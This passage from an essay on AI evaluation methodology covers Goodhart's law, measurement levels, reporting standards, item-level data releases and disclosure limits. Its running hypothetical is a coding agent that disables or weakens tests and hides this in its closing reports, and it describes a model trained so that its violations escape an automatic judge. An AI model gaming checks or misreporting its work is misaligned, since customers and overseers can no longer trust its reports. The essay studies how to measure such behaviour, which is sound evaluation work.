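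Rare faults, like rare failures, take longer to find. If a wrong account differs from the right one on a share *p* of inputs, the number of interventions needed to detect the fault grows in proportion to 1/*p*. An evaluator who suspects a particular instruction should therefore test it directly.

An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to the choice of observables. If adding a deadline changes how often the agent edits the test settings, then a level that omits deadlines is too coarse to explain or predict that behaviour. If changing the colour scheme of the login page makes no difference, the evaluator has some evidence for leaving the colour scheme out.

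The benchmark has limits as a guide for AI evaluation. Its systems are idealised, the researchers could change any part of them, and all the high-level accounts are deterministic. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a bad account can pass if someone constructs a complicated enough translation. The most important limit for choosing a level is that their metric only tests accounts that someone has already proposed. Several accounts of one system can be valid, and the metric can't determine which is simple enough, or detailed enough, for a particular purpose.

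### Is every level arbitrary?

Floridi distinguishes pluralism about levels from relativism. Many levels can be legitimate, but people can still rank them by how well they fit with other levels, how fully they use the available data, and how well they serve explanation and prediction. This is his answer to the charge that evaluators simply pick the level they like and then show that it is consistent.

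This reply works well when everyone has the same purpose. The company that wants to merge code without review has a reason to reject the plain pass-or-fail check, because the check misses 45 cases that the company cares about. Anyone who accepts the company's aim and its 1% limit can verify this.

The reply is less complete when people need different information. Suppose three groups read the results of the 400 conversations. The chatbot's operator needs the overall violation rate, 8%, to decide how many staff to hire to follow up conversations that go wrong. Its engineers need to know that 20 of the 32 violations concern self-harm so they can decide where to begin. A school that may offer the chatbot to its pupils cares most about severe failures on self-harm, which occur in 9% of conversations on that topic. Each group's level suits its purpose, so none has a reason to change it.

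Evaluators cannot always convert one result into another. For example, they cannot calculate the number of severe failures from the total number of violations, just as Floridi's wine buyers could not work out a wine's acidity from its price.

This causes no difficulty as long as each group makes its own decision. The operator can hire staff while the school declines to use the chatbot. But the developer has to make one decision about release, and Floridi's criteria don't determine whose purpose should count most. The developer could require the chatbot to meet every group's limit, but then the strictest group always decides, and each new group can only make release harder. Or it could give priority to those who would suffer the worst harm, which seems more reasonable to me for severe and irreversible failures. Either choice involves a judgement about fairness, which tests of validity can't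 settle.

Quigley and Maynard similarly concede that declaring a standard for their own audits doesn't answer the objection that it may be the wrong one, though it lets others inspect how the result depends on the standard and try an alternative. For evaluators, this means that the choice of level isn't entirely arbitrary, because anyone can show that many bad levels are unfit for a stated purpose, but the choice between purposes is still partly arbitrary.

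### When a metric becomes a target

Even a well-chosen level can stop being suitable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 violating replies in a test, and an automatic judge detects 80 of them. The developer trains the next version to avoid replies that the judge flags. The new version gives 50 violating replies, of which the judge detects 10. The reported number has fallen by 88%, although the actual number has fallen by only half. The judge's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 20% because training removed mainly the violations that the judge could detect.

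Coarse metrics are often easy to game because there are many ways to get the same result. An agent can turn a failure into a pass by repairing the code, weakening the test or switching it off. A finer metric rules out some of these methods, but developers can train against it too. It helps to keep some tests out of training and hidden from developers, and to have people regularly label a sample of the replies that the judge did not flag. In the example, such a sample would have shown that most violations were now escaping detection.

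Metrics also need revision because systems and their uses change. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with car safety. The industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. European regulators later included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Each change covered something earlier measures had ignored, and AI evaluation may have a similar gap. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

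A developer can fix the metric in advance and still revise it later, by keeping it unchanged for one release decision and making any revision before the next test begins. If the developer could revise it after seeing the results, they could dismiss any bad result by saying the metric was out of date.

Results from a revised metric also can't be compared directly with earlier results. Suppose version 4 of a chatbot has a violation rate of 2% under the old metric, and version 5 has a rate of 4% under a new one that detects more kinds of violation. If the evaluator also applies the new metric to version 4 and gets 6%, the rate has fallen by a third, even though the reported figure has doubled. Testing at least one version with both metrics takes little extra work if the developer has kept the old version or its full transcripts.

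## What should a report record about the choice?

A developer that has kept its transcripts can recalculate an old result under a new metric, but outsiders can do this only if the developer has published how it got the first result. A reader who learns only that an agent behaved badly in 1.8% of attempts doesn't know what counted as bad behaviour, who judged it or how often the agent tried each task. Any of these could change the number severalfold.

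### A record for one invented test

A report could record the choices discussed so far in eleven entries. The table shows these entries for a hypothetical evaluation of whether a coding agent hides that it has disabled a test, as the agent with the login page did.

| Choice | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | On website repairs, fewer than 3% of the agent's closing reports hide a disabled test, so customers can rely on them |
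| Construct definition | The agent switches off or weakens a test during the run, and its report doesn't mention this. Intent doesn't matter, and other false statements don't count |
| Observables | Kept: closing reports, tool calls, test counts. Discarded: the agent's written reasoning, and what customers did after reading the reports |
| System and harness | Version 2.1 of the agent, with the tools, instructions and filters that customers get, and one hour per run |
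| Success rule | An attempt fails if the report hides a disabled test. Runs that reach the time limit without a report do not count as failures |
| Unit of analysis | One attempt |
| Number of attempts | 5 at each of 200 tasks, or 1,000 in all |
| Judge and its errors | A language model flagged 18 attempts. Staff read all 18 and confirmed 15. They also read 200 of the other 982, chosen at random, and found 2 that the judge had missed |
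| Aggregation | Flagged attempts divided by all attempts, which gives 1.8% |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 1.1% to 2.8%, treating the attempts as independent and the judge as always right |
| Alternatives tried | An earlier judge prompt, which staff dropped after a pilot on other tasks because it flagged honest reports |

Readers need the entry on the judge to check the claim that the rate is below 3%. If they saw only the rate and its interval, they would accept the claim, because the whole interval lies below 3%. The judge missed 2 of the 200 unflagged attempts that staff read, or 1%, which suggests about 10 misses among all 982. Adding the 15 confirmed cases gives about 25, a rate of 2.5%. But because the sample is small, the judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to 32 cases, which would put the overall rate between 1.7% and 4.7%. The developer has therefore not shown that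 the rate is below 3%. Reading the remaining 782 reports would remove this particular doubt.

If the developer also publishes one line of data per attempt, a reader can regroup the results, for example by task. Suppose the 15 confirmed cases all come from four tasks, with 5, 4, 3 and 3 cases, and the failing test in each task needs a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent hid the disabled test in 15 of its 20 attempts at these tasks, or 75%. That rate is probably too high, because the reader picked the four tasks by their results, but a customer whose projects often need passwords would still learn far more from it than from the 1.8%. The clustering also makes the overall rate less certain. The standard error of the confirmed rate doubles from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points when it is calculated from tasks instead of attempts.

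The developer discarded the agent's written reasoning, so nobody can check it for signs that the agent hid the tests on purpose. Because the developer recorded that it discarded the reasoning, a careful reader will at least avoid quoting the result as a rate of intentional deception.

### Item-level data and OpenEval

Evaluators produce a line of data for every answer they score, but usually publish only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions, argues that evaluators should release these lines by default, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* is larger, with 92.1 million responses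 to 8.4 million items.

OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* sets out the archive's format. Each entry starts with an item and its source, and then adds:

- the model's name, settings, standing instructions and tools;
- the input the model actually received, which may differ from the original item, for instance because the evaluator added worked examples;
- the model's response;
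- each score, with the metric, any judge model and any marking guide.

In a sample entry, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answers a user's request at temperature zero, and GPT-4o scores the answer 0.78 using a checklist. Anyone could give the same answer to a different judge and compare the scores. The format has no dedicated field for the claim the evaluator wanted to support, the judge's error rates, or the settings the evaluator tried and dropped, so a reader would still need a record like the one above.

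The researchers used the archive to look for weak items in MMLU and in MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. For each item they calculated

discrimination = correlation between models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items.

A good item usually has a clearly positive value, because models that do well elsewhere are more likely to get it right. A value near zero or below can mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The table groups 567 MMLU items and 978 MMLU-Pro items by how well models did on them. It leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model got the same score.

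| Models' average score on the item | MMLU items | Their mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Their mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

A quarter of the MMLU items are in the first row, where models scored below the 25% that guessing would give and models that were strong elsewhere did no better than weak ones. Some of these items may simply be very hard, but someone should check their answer keys. MMLU-Pro has better discrimination in every row, as its designers intended, though more than a third of its items are now easy for most models. The two sets of models also differ (66 from before November 2023 for MMLU, 72 from after June 2024 for MMLU-Pro), which may explain part of the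 gap.

A sound question can have low discrimination if it covers a topic that the rest of the benchmark neglects, because it would correlate poorly with the total score. Many models also share training data or descend from one another, so 72 models provide less evidence than 72 unrelated ones would.

The clearest case of a mismatched construct is Task 15 of bAbI, an older benchmark, which is meant to test basic deduction. Each item lists which animals are afraid of which, states that Emily, for example, is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get right or wrong. One group contained only items whose answer was "sheep", another had the answer "wolf" in 326 of its 329 items, and nearly all of the third had the answer "mouse" or "cat". If the task measured only deduction, the items would not group by answer. A model's score therefore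 depends partly on which animals it tends to name as frightening, and nobody could have discovered this from average scores.

A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro found four patterns that looked more like kinds of reasoning than school subjects. Items in the same subject could follow different patterns, so a breakdown by subject may be the wrong one for explaining a model's errors. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, partly because GPT-5 suggested the names for the patterns before people revised them. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate each item's difficulty and the sources of variation in scores. These estimates also require results for individual items.

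Releasing all this creates work, but OpenEval's developers argue that the responses already exist, so evaluators only have to convert, check and upload them, and shared software can do much of the conversion. They concede that maintaining a common archive takes lasting funds and coordination. Their argument is convincing for multiple-choice answers but less so for agent transcripts, which may run to hundreds of pages and which someone may have to search for passwords and personal data before release.

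### What the existing frameworks cover

Several groups have listed what an evaluator should document. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the elements that existing evaluations share, from the target and the task to the metric and the analysis of results, but does not set requirements.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

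*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard, developed with the help of 23 experts, for the reports that developers publish with new models. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Readers can grade a report on each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

The table compares the three with the eleven entries in the record.

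| Choice | Conceptual framework | Network's guide | STREAM checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the results that would rule a capability in or out |
| Construct definition | Only the name of the capability | Yes, with what it leaves out | Only the capability and the threat it relates to |
| Observables kept and discarded | No | Full logs, but no list of what is missing | No |
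| System and harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit of analysis | No | Only through the aggregation rule | No |
| Number of attempts | Only as a limit on queries | Yes | Yes |
| Judge and its error rates | Who judges, and with what instructions | A check against human judgements | Whether anyone compared the judge with people or other judges |
| Aggregation | Only the metric | Yes | Only the type of statistic, such as a mean or maximum |
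| Uncertainty | Yes, where it applies | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives tried | No | Yes, including discarded settings | Results under other test conditions |

None of the three calls for reporting the judge's two kinds of error separately. If asked to compare the judge with people, the developer in the invented test could report that it agreed with staff on 98% of the attempts they read (213 of 218). That figure would not show how many cases the judge missed.

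The network's guide has the fullest advice on alternatives. It advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one part of the test, calculate the final result on another, and record what they tried and why they dropped it. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items, but it notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. With 200 tasks, that split would leave only 40 to 60 for the final result, and even zero failures on 50 independent tasks couldn't rule out a failure rate of 6%.

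But the guide mostly covers what evaluators should keep, and they can keep full logs without sharing them with readers. It also excludes the interpretation of results, red teaming, tests of agents and tests of propensities. The invented test falls outside the guide both because it tests an agent and because it measures a propensity, although the network says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

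STREAM is stronger on the link between a result and a conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would show that their conclusion is wrong, whether they registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it in full by thoroughly describing a poor test.

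NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers some of what the network leaves out. It applies to agents as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released the draft in January 2026, took comments until the end of March and describes the practices as voluntary. The network's guide still cites this first draft, mainly for detail on test objectives and settings. A separate NIST draft offers templates for documenting datasets and models, as CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports.

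Two shorter lists fill gaps. EvalEval, a project that publishes summary cards for evaluations, asks for the harness and its version, the reasoning budget, how the harness handles long contexts and the number of attempts. Readers needed most of these facts to see why Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 were not comparable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. Such conflicts deserve a twelfth entry in the record, because the developer of the invented agent also chose the test, the judge and the 3% limit.

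### What developers have disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. Two of them graded most of the evaluations independently, and the companies had a chance to object.

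For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the information, and for 8 of those at least one report gave all of it. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would disprove the conclusions. No single evaluation in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any of its tests, even counting partial answers, and none in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23.

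An unexplained choice of test version can change a conclusion. OpenAI tested o3 and its earlier model o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks the one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models, probably because the easier version could no longer distinguish them.

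OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, OpenAI could have added a sentence on how the easier format might affect the comparison, to warn readers not to conclude that o3 had made no progress.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. A reader deciding how worried to be would surely want to see the expert scores.

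These reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed what developers disclose. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that already published more than most, so other developers' reports at the time were probably less complete.

### When the details cannot be public

The most common objection to releasing test items is contamination, since developers may train later models on them. OpenEval argues that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent. A developer with a list of the test items can filter them out of its training data, and outsiders with item-level responses can look for signs that it failed to. This argument holds for accidental contamination, but a developer that wants a higher score can use the same list to train on the items.

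They therefore accept three safeguards: withholding some items, limiting access to verified researchers, and releasing items after a fixed delay. ISED goes further, arguing that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test because developers can use the released items to generate similar training data.

Hidden items also help detect contamination. Suppose an evaluator splits 400 items at random, publishes half, and later finds that a model scores 90% on the public half and 75% on the hidden half. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, as is a difference in difficulty between the two random halves. The check can still miss contamination if the developer trained on close imitations of the public items, since that could raise both scores. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images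 and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Evaluators can often release the score on each item without releasing the items. A table showing which models got which numbered items right would have been enough to find the weak MMLU items, but not to learn what was wrong with them, which required reading the text. The problem with bAbI would have been harder to identify from such a table, because the researchers had to know the answers to see what the items in each group had in common.

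The same approach helps with privacy. Customers of the invented agent may not want their code published, so the developer could instead release a table with 1,000 rows, one per attempt, listing the task number, the type of task, the judge's verdict and the staff's verdict where there is one. A reader could repeat every calculation above from this table, or arrange it as a measurement tree, without seeing any code, but would have to trust the verdicts. Even a summary of users' conversations can identify someone if a category contains only one or two people, so the evaluator may have to merge small categories and lose some detail. Verified access doesn't solve this alone, since registering a researcher doesn't remove the duty to protect the people in the data.

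Some tests contain instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. ISED recommends giving a general account to the public, more detail to governments and other trusted bodies, and full details of any weakness to the developer who has to fix it. The public account can still explain how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, and perhaps include harmless made-up examples. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The statement is much more informative if it describes what the body checked and found, such as "We labelled 100 of the replies again and disagreed with the judge on four", than if it gives only a verdict, such as "we consider the test sound".

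Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information, and ISED does not list it as grounds for doing so. A company may reasonably want to protect its harness code or the questions in an expensive private test, but it can still describe what the harness does, for example that it keeps notes between steps and stops after an hour. Competitors would gain very little from learning the number of attempts, the unit of analysis, the judge's error rates or the metrics the company tried and dropped, and these are the details readers most need to recalculate the result.
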